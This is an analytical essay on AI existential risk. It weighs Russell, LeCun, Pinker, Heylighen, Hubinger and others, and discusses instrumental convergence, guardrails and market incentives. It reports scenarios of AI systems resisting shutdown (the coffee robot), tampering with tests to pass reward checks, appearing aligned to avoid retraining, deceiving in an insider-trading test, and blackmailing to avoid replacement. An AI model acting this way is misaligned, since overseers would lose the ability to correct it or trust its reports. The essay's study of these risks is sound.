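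That is a good reason to reject the idea that AI must be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees, but it is less reassuring about whether we could control AI. A weak chess player can understand the rules and know that the world champion will beat her without knowing which move will do it. Russell compares switching off a superintelligent machine to beating AlphaGo, the program that defeated the best human players of the board game Go, "just by putting stones on the right squares". The comparison holds only if the machine has already prepared against being switched off, so it doesn't apply if people keep control from the start.

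Even with these limits, Carlsmith keeps a more modest worry. Intelligent agency has transformed the Earth on an unprecedented scale, and it is reasonable to wonder whether people could control much more of it. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he put it above 10%. Those estimates come from a separate six-premise argument about incentives, alignment and deployment, so they should not count as extra support for the ape comparison.

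In the first essay of a later series, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species "more powerful than humans", and the conclusion "That's scary". He again says that the logic is far from airtight. This version is easier to accept than the numbered one because it assumes AGIs would be more powerful than humans instead of inferring this from their intelligence, but that assumption is the part that most needs an argument.

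### Is "more intelligent" a meaningful phrase?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, denies that the third premise makes sense. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, so nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do. Kelly concludes that if there is no single scale, "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

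Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning "smarter than a chimpanzee" would be meaningless too. That would be "cold comfort" to chimpanzees and other species that survive only because people allow it. Carlsmith adds that houses can be better or worse in many respects, but a mansion can still be preferable to a shack.

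The reply succeeds against Kelly's conclusion, because an animal can lose control of its future to a species that it beats at some mental tasks, even if neither ranks higher overall. Kelly's objection does mean that the third premise must specify which abilities matter, and short-term memory evidently isn't one of them. In Carlsmith's six-premise argument, the relevant tasks are those that bring power in today's world, including scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion. A machine could outdo the best humans at those tasks even if squirrels were better at finding acorns.

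Kelly also expects trade-offs, so that a mind that can do everything would do each thing less well than a specialised mind. He draws a comparison with the industrial revolution, noting that machines as a class can beat any person at running or lifting, but after 200 years no single machine beats an average person at everything. This is an argument against a single all-purpose superintelligence. It is a weaker argument against the concern that people's fate would depend on AI, because gorillas also face many specialists, such as loggers and road builders, rather than one supreme human. A collection of specialised AI systems could likewise determine what happens to people, whether or not the systems worked together.

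He also argues that thinking is only part of progress. Nobody can cure cancer just by reading everything written about it, because finding a cure requires experiments that take time and yield contradictory data. This is right, and it makes a sudden takeover through intelligence alone less plausible. But a machine could run experiments or ask people to run them, so the need for data slows the growth of its power without limiting how powerful it can become.

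Kelly asks why humans might not already be at or near the limit of intelligence. Vinding offers evidence from chess, where ability can be measured on a single scale. A beginner has a rating of about 300, the highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and the estimates Vinding cites put perfect play at about 3600. The gap between the beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfect play. Vinding admits that chess does not represent all abilities. Even if it did, a player rated 700 points below an opponent would score only about 1.5% of the available points, so humans could be near the limit of intelligence and still be far enough behind an AGI to depend on it.

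### One case and a general law

The rise of humans is a single case, so it is weak evidence for a law that the more intelligent party gains control. Humans differ from gorillas in language, hands and group size as well as intelligence, and one case cannot show which of these differences mattered. Ngo himself says that human success also took a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", which makes the lesson harder to apply to machines that may have no such drive. The case is also weaker evidence because people chose it for its striking outcome.

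Other pairs of species do not follow the supposed law that the more intelligent species controls the less intelligent one. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online forum post whose writer calls it "underinformed musings", points out that chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, which fairly often kill them. The writer knows of no pattern in which the most intelligent animal in an area controls the rest. Perhaps humans gained control only by crossing a threshold that no other animal has crossed. In that case, we can infer little about AI from the gorillas unless there is another threshold above us.

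Vinding thinks the decisive steps cannot happen twice. One was the move from having no symbolic language to having one that can express complex concepts, and the other was the move from having no cumulative technology to having tools that each generation improves. A machine could improve on human physics, but it could not repeat the step from having no physics to having some. He says this does not justify complacency about AI.

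People who replied to the forum post argued that differences of degree could be enough for machines to leave people behind, without crossing a new threshold. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while software can copy itself in seconds or minutes. One person thought that someone who was awake for only one day a month, while everyone else carried on as usual, would be overwhelmed after a few waking days. *Keep The Future Human* imagines a chief executive whose staff all work a hundred times faster than she does. If she slept for eight hours, each of them would do 800 hours of work, or 20 ordinary working weeks. These are decent arguments, but they rest on facts about software and add little to the evidence from apes.

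Another reply is that the more intelligent side does not win every kind of contest. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly commits to going straight can beat a more intelligent opponent, whose best response is to swerve. People can make such commitments and threats against a machine, unlike gorillas facing people. But a machine could commit itself too, and if both sides do so, both are harmed, as when neither driver swerves.

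Defenders of the comparison mostly accept that it does not establish a general law. Ngo says that humans and AI are not fully analogous, but that humans are the best example we have of general intelligence. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) also starts from animals and humans, as the only existing instance of general intelligence, and argues that researchers should revise their dominant vision of AGI and their expectations about its safety. Such different lessons from the same case suggest that it constrains conclusions only loosely. The case does show that control of this kind is possible, because it has happened once. How likely it is to happen again depends on what machines can do, what they aim at and what people let them do.

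Ngo's last defence is that an uncertain argument can still deserve to be taken seriously. He borrows an analogy from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within the next century. People might doubt that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile, but they would still work hard to prepare. Ngo warns against applying this reasoning to every risk, however small. He thinks that if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1%, the concepts and arguments would probably be fundamentally confused, and researchers would have to clear up that confusion before they could start making AI safer.

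## The case that intelligence brings no wish to dominate

If people would depend on the aims of a more intelligent machine, it matters where those aims would come from. Several psychologists, biologists and computer scientists think people fear a takeover because they mistakenly assume that ambition is part of intelligence. In their view, people assume this because humans are both the most intelligent animals on Earth and ambitious.

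Pinker (2015) defines intelligence in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says that the goal comes from elsewhere. Human goals, he argues, come from natural selection, which is competitive, so human reasoning evolved alongside a desire to beat rivals. He attributes the behavior of despots and serial killers to testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He finds it telling that people who fear AI rarely imagine it developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to rule. Similarly, the biologist Mark Pagel (2015) argues in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* that self-interest belongs to things that want to reproduce, and that computers do not mind being switched off.

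In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligence, like horns, helps an animal survive but does not create a drive to dominate. AI systems never had to survive and breed, so they did not need a survival instinct. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. The elephants are the better evidence, because the two sexes presumably differ little in intelligence but greatly in how much they fight for rank.

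LeCun has since added a comparison with the workplace, noting in a post quoted in Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* that political, business and military leaders often have staff who are cleverer than they are. He expects AI assistants to have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". In another post, reported in The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he says that machines will surpass people in every domain, but that humans will remain the "apex species" because they will set the agenda.

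The comparison with staff shows that a cleverer subordinate may not want the top job. It shows less about what she would do if nobody could dismiss her. A minister's adviser needs her salary, and the police would stop her if she tried to seize his office. And a minister who cannot check her advice already depends on her aims, even though he has the formal authority.

### One premise, two conclusions

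Both sides accept that intelligence does not determine a machine's goals. Pinker's claim that goals are "extraneous" to intelligence is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker concludes that a machine would not want to rule people unless someone gave it that desire, and Bostrom concludes the same about caring for people. Both can be right, since a machine might neither want to rule people nor care about them.

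Pinker and LeCun expect that a machine with no wish to dominate would just do its job. Bostrom and Russell reply that the job itself would give the machine reasons to keep itself switched on and gain resources.

Pinker calls the usual scenarios behind this worry "self-refuting" in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands what people meant when they asked it to make them happy. Pinker thinks that understanding a speaker's intentions and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence.

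He is probably right that a very capable machine would understand what people meant. But by his own argument, the machine could understand what people want without wanting it too.

His point about testing is stronger. Engineers added safeguards to table saws and cars without a new moral philosophy, and he expects them to do the same for AI. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because engineers and governments learnt from accident statistics. If AI follows this pattern, safeguards will be part of ordinary product work and require no special effort.

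This kind of learning works only if accidents are small enough to recover from and there is enough time between them to change the design. Pinker assumed there would be time. In 2015 he described progress in AI as "hype-defyingly slow", and in 2019 he wrote that AI systems succeeded only at problems that needed no abstract reasoning. AI systems have since proved and disproved mathematical conjectures, so he seems to have overestimated how long people would have to learn.

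### The coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun shared the *Scientific American* article on Facebook, where Russell and others challenged it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. It began when a reader, Elliot Olds, objected that an AI system told to make money on the stock market would resist shutdown, because it could not trade while off.

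Russell offered a smaller example, a Markov decision process in which a robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best policy for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot hatred or a survival instinct. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person would switch the robot off one time in 100. Leaving the person alone is then worth 0.99, and pressing the button is worth 1. Pressing the button remains better however small the risk of being switched off, because the robot gets reward only for coffee.

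LeCun replied that the robot no longer has a reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. He said that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and only someone incompetent would leave no way to add new ones later. He also argued that a superintelligent machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person, and that a machine specialised in stopping dangerous machines would beat a general one with similar computing resources.

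The safeguards work in the example as Russell set it up. If the robot loses 10 for harming a person, pressing the button is worth −9, so the robot doesn't press it. But it could still lock the kitchen door. Zador, arguing on LeCun's side, pointed out that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Neither action would incur the penalty, and afterwards nobody could stop the robot. Russell replied that this was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid.

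Zador also argued that killing people would be a bad plan for a robot that was not all-powerful, since survivors might retaliate. If retaliation would stop the robot 5% of the time, pressing the button is worth only 0.95, which is less than 0.99. Russell complained that Zador had changed the example. Zador's point is still fair for real robots, but it means their good behaviour depends on their being too weak to rule out retaliation.

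LeCun compared leaving out safeguards to building cars without brakes. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that did not share human values. Russell answered that people do it all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, because a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

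Russell and LeCun were both right about Facebook. The company chose a bad objective, and it could correct it because its staff still controlled the software. Russell's harder case was climate change, which he raised when LeCun said that existential threats have to be "explicitly designed". On Russell's account, fossil-fuel companies foresaw global warming five decades ago and campaigned successfully against attempts to restrain them, although nobody had founded them to endanger humanity. The people who ran those companies wanted money before they joined, so the case is poor evidence about what a machine would want. But it does show that serious harm can happen without anyone intending it.

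LeCun proposed having AI systems set the objectives of other AI systems. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images, for instance, and another learns to tell them from real ones. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, replied that these judging networks tend to be biased. If the judging network stops learning, the other network settles on a single kind of output that the judging network mistakes for real. So an AI system that supervised a stronger one would have to keep improving, or the stronger one could learn to exploit its mistakes.

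At the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objective and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about how likely someone was to accidentally build a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell would not be.

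The exchange did not settle whether people could still correct a powerful machine. LeCun thought machines would be easier to control than people, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly. That is true as long as the machine does not prevent them, and Russell's example was meant to show why it might. Bengio added that more powerful agents can exploit a flawed objective more easily and do more damage, which leaves people less time to react. He also worried that one greedy person might release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to make a safe one.

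### LeCun's built-in limits

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, expects AI to try to "get more control" and wants companies to give it "maternal instincts" towards people, Rogelberg reported in August 2025 in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea, "objective-driven AI". According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun wants to build AI systems that can act only to achieve specific goals within strict guardrails, including subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules such as not running people over.

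LeCun describes these guardrails as the machine's equivalent of instincts. In a 2019 article, he and Zador argued that AI was safe because it lacked certain drives. The guardrail proposal would instead make AI safe by building in other drives. The two arguments are compatible, but the second depends on engineers getting the drives right.

*Learning Abstractions*, an interview (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), describes the kind of machine LeCun has in mind in more detail. It would have a "world model" that predicts how each possible action would change the world. Someone would specify a target state, and the machine would search for a sequence of actions that leads there. Such a machine is much like the coffee robot, so its guardrails would have to exclude every harmful plan that would reach the target.

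The proposal's one strength is that a machine that considers only plans within its guardrails would reject a plan to remove them, if removing them broke a rule. Bostrom's argument that agents preserve their goals would then work in people's favour, because a machine that really aimed at subservience would have a reason to remain subservient.

The guardrails are hard to define. A robot's sensors can detect fairly well whether its arm is about to hit someone. Empathy and subservience have no such simple measure, so engineers would probably have to train a network to recognise them. The machine would then search for plans that the network rates highly, including plans it rates highly by mistake. Bengio had pointed out this weakness in 2019.

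LeCun expects people to direct AI systems much as a supervisor directs doctoral students. Even if the machines are better researchers, he says, "we will still be their boss". He is also confident partly because he thinks such machines are far off. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he said language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. He also dismissed fears of security disasters, saying that email had brought spam and scams, and people had fixed those. If he is right about language models, engineers have longer to design good guardrails, but they may still fail.

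### Heylighen on values and survival

Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, gives the argument from evolution a more detailed biological basis in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). A living thing must keep rebuilding itself from food and energy or die, so natural selection favoured organisms with inner mechanisms that steer them towards what keeps them alive. For example, an animal that spits out bitter berries avoids poison without having to learn which berries are deadly. Heylighen thinks that all values began with mechanisms like this, and that competition for scarce resources added a drive to overpower rivals.

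A language model does not maintain itself. If the electricity fails, it stops and does nothing to restore the supply. People select AI systems for usefulness, and Heylighen thinks this makes the systems submissive and inclined to flatter. He worries more about chatbots that encourage people's delusions than about ones that want power.

Heylighen reaches Pinker's conclusion but rejects the premise that Pinker shares with Bostrom. He argues that intelligence cannot be separated from values in practice, because of the "frame problem", the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant to a decision. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10^88 possible sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. An intelligent system needs a way to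 pick out the few options worth considering, and Heylighen thinks values provide it.

Heylighen argues that language models get their values from human writing. They continue a text plausibly, and since most authors write what their readers will find acceptable, the plausible continuation is usually decent. A language model asked to maximise paperclip production would therefore not suggest using human flesh, even if the chemistry allowed it. He adds that a machine that tried to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for termites, rust, tree roots and sunspots, and would never finish.

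This is a good reason to doubt that any machine could calculate the best plan for the whole universe, but it does not show that a machine needs humane values to choose what to think about. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun explains that programs for chess and Go use a neural network to score the possible moves and explore only the most promising. Such a program has learnt what is relevant, and its only aim is to win. Heylighen could reply that the real world is far less orderly than a board game. That is true, but people still pursue wealth and power in it by rules of thumb. A machine could also be dangerous without removing every obstacle, since the coffee robot, for example, has to deal with only one person.

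Heylighen may also be too optimistic about what language models learn from text. He thinks published writing is very unlikely to include criminal plans, but novels, histories and court reports describe murders and coups in detail. He concedes that a language model trying to save a user's job might look for incriminating information about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. He expects guardrails to prevent this, but if the model needs them, the values it learned from text were not enough.

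### Agents that learn by finishing tasks

The argument that language models absorb human values is strongest when they learn mainly by imitating text. But developers also train AI agents by reinforcement, which makes actions that led to a reward more likely in future. A computer can check an agent's programs or mathematical proofs without a person rating each answer. When the reward comes only at the end of a long task, training strengthens the steps that led to success, whether or not a person would have approved of them.

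Suppose an agent has to write software that passes a set of tests. At first, it tampers with the tests in one attempt in 1,000. Tampering always works, while honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. If each round of training makes each method more common in proportion to its success rate, the ratio of tampering to honest attempts grows fivefold every round. After five rounds, about 76% of attempts involve tampering, even though imitating human text had made it rare at the start.

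Real training is more complicated than this, and developers can penalise tampering when they detect it. Heylighen discusses this kind of "reward hacking" and warns that pressure to maximise a single measure makes it more likely. His warning applies to agents that companies reward for finishing tasks, so his reassurance about language models does not fully apply to those agents.

Rewards for finished tasks could likewise teach an agent to avoid being switched off, even though it has no body to maintain and never competed for food. This would require that the agent face interruptions during training and get more reward when it prevented them. Heylighen claims that nothing in the selection or training of AI would produce a desire for power. If he means a love of rank, this is convincing, since an agent trained to write software gets no reward for humiliating its rivals. But the claim is too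 strong if he also means to rule out seeking control as a way to finish the task.

Heylighen does expect AI to be dangerous if agents can copy themselves with variations. The versions that spread best would become more common whether or not they were useful to people, and they might compete with people for electricity. He therefore advises against giving AI agents the ability to copy themselves.

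## The case that capable AI would turn out good

A machine that doesn't seek to dominate people might still do them no good, so the most hopeful position requires a reason to expect good aims, or at least good conduct. Some of its defenders expect a machine that reasons better to discover what is right and act on it. Others expect machines that learn from human writing to pick up human values along with the language. Still others expect market demand to favor machines that behave well, because customers have no reason to buy a product that harms them.

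### Moral truth

Suppose careful thinking can discover truths about right and wrong, as it discovers truths about numbers. A machine that reasons better than people should then make fewer moral mistakes. The argument needs a further premise to get from knowing what is right to doing it, and that premise comes from Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher. Kant thought that morality binds every rational being, whatever that being wants. One of his examples is a man who borrows money on a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep. The lie works only because people generally trust such promises, so the man depends on a rule while breaking it. Kant thought reason alone could show him that this was wrong. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers discussed what Kant's view would mean for superintelligence. If Kant was right, a sufficiently rational machine would behave morally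 even if nobody had trained it to.

A follower of Hume will answer that the man may see all this and still want the money. Kantians can say that a machine like him would not be fully rational, but, as Bostrom pointed out, it could still be very good at planning. Moral convergence would protect people only if developers could not build such a machine, and nobody has shown that it is impossible.

Even a machine that acted on moral truth might be bad for humanity. Suppose morality requires producing as much happiness as possible, and the energy needed to support one person could run a hundred software minds, each as happy as that person. The machine would then have a duty to replace people. Kant's theory gives humans more protection, because it forbids using one rational being merely as a means to benefit others. But it would protect rational machines equally, so a Kantian machine might think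 that people wronged it by switching it off.

Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades and once headed research at the Singularity Institute, argues instead from observation that intelligence and good values tend to go together. His late 2025 essay *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He grants that in theory an arbitrarily intelligent mind could have arbitrarily stupid values, but thinks that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and also tend to be more compassionate. He says humans have broader compassion than most other mammals because their intelligence lets them empathise with creatures unlike themselves.

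Compassion in mammals may come from maternal care rather than intelligence. Mammals feed their young with milk, so natural selection favoured mothers who cared about their offspring, and no machine has had that history. Intelligence may well help an animal work out what another one feels, but a torturer needs that skill too. Humans have the broadest compassion of any species, and they also run factory farms.

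Goertzel argues more convincingly that nobody will choose an AGI at random from all possible minds. He agrees with pessimists that a mind chosen that way would almost certainly not care about humans, but he says developers will start with some version of human values and an initial purpose of serving at least some people. This is a fair objection to anyone who infers what is likely from what is possible. It doesn't show how good the result would be, because developers can aim for human values and still miss.

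Goertzel is also less committed than his title suggests to the view that AGI would be good by default. He says its impact will depend on its design, its ownership, and the uses that shape its early learning. He doubts that language models can lead to human-level AGI, and he thinks systems built to predict the next word or maximise one company's profit are less likely to turn out well than the self-reflective system his team is building. So his hope depends on people building AGI differently from how the largest companies are trying to, which would count as special effort.

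### Learning values from people

Others see language models themselves as the main reason for hope. In *Alignment By Default*, published in August 2020, John Wentworth asked whether ordinary deep learning might produce aligned AI without any special method, and put the chance at about 10%. Three years later, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope were far more confident. According to a critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, their essay *AI is easy to control* put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%.

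Belrose and Pope argued that human values must be fairly simple, because nearly everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. They concluded that an AI system could learn morality early and would want to help people keep it moral as it grew more powerful. They also thought training would remove hidden plots. Training changes a network's weights, the numbers inside it, in whatever direction improves its score. If part of the network is planning a murder, training can improve the score by using that part for something else.

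*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, by a campaigner for a moratorium on AI, accepts that a capable system would easily learn what people value but denies that it would therefore care about those things. Children already want many of the things their parents want, such as chocolate and company, but an alien child born wanting to sort pebbles might learn the language perfectly and still want to sort pebbles. One participant in the discussion under *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* gave the human example of sociopaths who had a normal upbringing, and who presumably understood the same moral lessons as everyone else without coming to care about them.

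The dispute about hidden plots is harder to settle. Suppose two systems give identical answers throughout training, one because it cares about people and the other because it expects that any other answer would lead to retraining. Both earn the same score, so the score can't determine which one training produces. Plotting does take up capacity, as Belrose and Pope say, but a system that can simply wait needs to do very little of it. Which system developers get then depends mostly on which is easier to reach from the network's starting point. Developers can read every weight, which should help them tell the two apart, although *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* notes a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding them.

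The AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (November 2025) that models learn what is good and bad from human text before developers train them to be assistants, and that the later training quickly leads them to behave well. He was "fairly convinced" of this. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that he left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

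One of Garriga-Alonso's examples comes from Apollo, a group that tests AI systems for deception. A colleague told a model acting as a share trader that a merger was about to become public, and warned it about insider trading. A second colleague then said everyone was counting on the model, and it bought 2,000 shares. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model reasonably inferred that its manager wanted the trade and wanted to be able to deny it. The rate of such conduct fell to nearly zero when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to almost 100% when they encouraged it.

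This is good evidence that the model was trying to please its employers, but not that human writing had made it good. A principled trader would not break the law nearly every time the firm encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso's own summary, that models keep getting better at following the developer's intent, is also about obedience.

This hope is also in tension with Pinker and LeCun's argument that machines would be safe because they would lack the motives evolution gave people, such as a wish to dominate. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that models "inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations" from human text. People write about ambition and revenge as well as kindness, so anyone who relies on both arguments has to explain why a model would absorb the kindness but not the rest. Heylighen's claim that most published writing is decent would be part of the explanation.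 Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* examines the opposite view, held by Yudkowsky and Soares, that a trained AI's drives would be too alien to be safe. Human-like motives would remove that worry but wouldn't guarantee safety, since many people have been dangerous.

### Present models and stronger ones

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, thinks highly of current models and would probably trust the considered values of one, Claude 3 Opus, over those of an average person. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he expects alignment to get harder, because people can still read what models do and spot what is wrong with it. Once a system's work is too complicated for its overseers to follow, they can no longer check whether a training method has worked.

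He also explains why human writing may offer less protection as models improve. A language model can play many characters, and further training strengthens the ones that do well at the task. A weak model plays a superintelligence badly, so training favours more modest characters, many of them drawn from fiction about AI. A much stronger model could play a superintelligence well, but no human text describes a real one, so the model would have to guess how one behaves. It might guess that a superintelligence is kind, but developers would have little control over the guess, and a malign superintelligent character would hide its aims better than today's models do.

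Hubinger worries about training agents on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. An agent with lasting goals of its own would have a reason to appear aligned during training, so that developers wouldn't change those goals. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being a catastrophic problem, and it is still his largest worry.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) titled their paper *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. That criticism would be serious if it applied to Hubinger, because a theory that no good behaviour could count against would be worthless. But he lowered his estimate of the chance that learning to predict text would by itself produce a catastrophically misaligned model, from 5–10% to 1–5%, after much larger models showed no sign of this. His worry about long tasks concerns a kind of training that he says developers had barely begun, so the good behaviour of 2025's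 models is weak evidence against it.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he recalls being nervous in early 2025, when models that had undergone a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and deceiving people in evaluations. His team then wrote examples of good conduct and built new training exercises aimed at one such fault, a willingness to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of blackmail in Anthropic's tests was essentially zero. This suggests that the fault was fairly easy to fix, at least as far as Anthropic can measure it. But a specialist team had to fix it, so the result doesn't show that AI behaves well by default.

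*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Suppose an old model does something harmful in one task in 1,000, causing £100 of damage each time, and a new one does so in one task in 10,000 but has enough authority to cause £10,000 of damage. The new model causes harm a tenth as often, but the average damage per task rises from 10p to £1.

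### What customers pay for

The market argument is that companies have a selfish reason to make their products helpful and safe, because a system that ignored its users or deleted their files would lose sales to one that did not. This argument doesn't depend on moral truth or human-like motives, and it fits "good by default" more literally than the others because it requires nothing beyond product work. Pinker's table saws and cars are examples of this incentive working, and Garriga-Alonso says markets have been "remarkably aligned so far", though he fears what they will do in future.

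Buyers can only reward what they notice. A customer can tell whether an assistant has booked the right flight, but not whether it would behave as well if it no longer expected anyone to check. A rival product that was safer in this respect would look the same to her. In many digital businesses, the user is not the buyer. According to Müller, a large part of the internet depends on attention and personal data, which companies collect by deception and by encouraging addiction, yet people still use these services and advertisers still pay for them.

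Harm to outsiders is a more basic problem. Suppose a firm rents an AI agent that earns it £50,000 a year and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing £100 million of damage to strangers. The average damage is £100,000 a year, twice what the firm earns. Society would gain if the firm spent £10,000 on a safeguard that removed the risk, but a firm that isn't liable for the damage would only lose £10,000. If the law makes the firm compensate the victims, a wealthy firm will buy the safeguard. A firm worth only £1 million can't pay more than that, so it expects to lose £1,000 a year and has no financial reason to spend £10,000. Liability would also fail for the worst outcomes, because no court would be left to award damages.

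Regulation can help by requiring the safeguard in advance. In December 2025 Russell said he believed safe AI was possible but that companies would not deliver it without regulation, Transformer reports. He thinks they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, likewise says the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. If they are right, the market alone will produce polite and useful assistants but leave too much of the larger risk in place.

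### Good character and obedience

Anthropic publishes a "constitution" in which it asks its Claude models to be good, wise and virtuous. One might hope that such a machine would also accept human control. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested this in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* by training models on different sets of written principles. A model first answered a request, such as one for help stealing a grandfather's wallet. A model working from the principles then criticised and rewrote the answer, and the researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers.

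They used three constitutions. The virtuous one drew on Aristotle's ethics and promoted honesty, temperance, justice, the pursuit of excellence, autonomy and a sense of self-worth. The subordinate one drew on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave" and promoted obedience, care for humanity and acceptance of one's assigned function. The generic one listed ordinary principles for a helpful and harmless assistant.

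Del Pinal and colleagues measured what they call existential risk by asking the models whether they would endorse 779 statements, such as that the best way to achieve one's goals is to gain as much power as possible. They also put larger models into simulated office jobs. In 50 of these scenarios, someone with apparent authority pressed the model to give up something, such as access to computing power or the freedom to act without approval. In 240 others, the model read staff emails about a plan to replace or restrict it. They separately tested whether the models would help with ordinary wrongdoing, such as harassment or making weapons.

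At every amount of training, the virtuous models endorsed risky statements most often and the subordinate models least often. When the researchers trained a generic model further, virtuous examples made it endorse more of these statements, subordinate examples made it endorse fewer, and additional generic examples made no significant difference. The virtuous models also resisted more in the office scenarios, but they were about as good as the generic models at refusing harmful requests. The subordinate models were worse at refusing them. Del Pinal and colleagues think this is to be expected, because a machine that complies with people against its own judgement will also comply when they want something vicious.

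The title claims more than the experiments can support. The virtuous constitution includes autonomy and self-worth, so it is not surprising that models trained on it defended their independence, and a constitution that gave more weight to humility might produce different results. In the email scenarios, the score counted arguing or asking for reconsideration as acting against the decision, just as it counted blackmail, although an employee who asks her manager to reconsider is not dangerous. Del Pinal and colleagues say they measured dispositions that would make a powerful system more independent, not its ultimate goals. A virtuous superintelligence might, as they also say, decide to let people flourish, but people would then depend on its decision, as gorillas depend on ours.

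The study gives decent evidence that models are harder to overrule when trained for independent good character and easier to misuse when trained for submission. A developer might find a mixture that works, such as training a model to refuse unethical orders but never resist being switched off. The experiments did not test a constitution of that kind.

### Good for whom

An obedient AGI would be good for the people it obeyed, but good for everyone else only if those people wished them well. The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks the focus on catastrophe from AGI is a distraction for roughly this reason. Project Syndicate quotes him as saying that what matters is "who controls [the technology], what their objectives are", and how governments regulate them. He is too quick to dismiss the risk of catastrophe, since nobody controls a machine that resists correction. But his point becomes more important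 as alignment improves, because the more reliably an AGI obeys, the more its effects depend on who controls it.

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. A general planning a coup has to worry that his soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that wants to watch everyone has to find enough willing informers. Machines that never refuse would remove that limit. Facial recognition is already a modest example. The same Project Syndicate article describes a study by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, which found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. The importing countries also appear less likely to become mature democracies. The technology serves whoever buys it, even if this pattern arises partly because governments already heading towards repression are the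 ones that buy the cameras.

If a few weeks of work can make a model decent, someone who gains control of the model can probably undo that work. Leike remarks in a footnote to *Alignment is not solved* that it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable.

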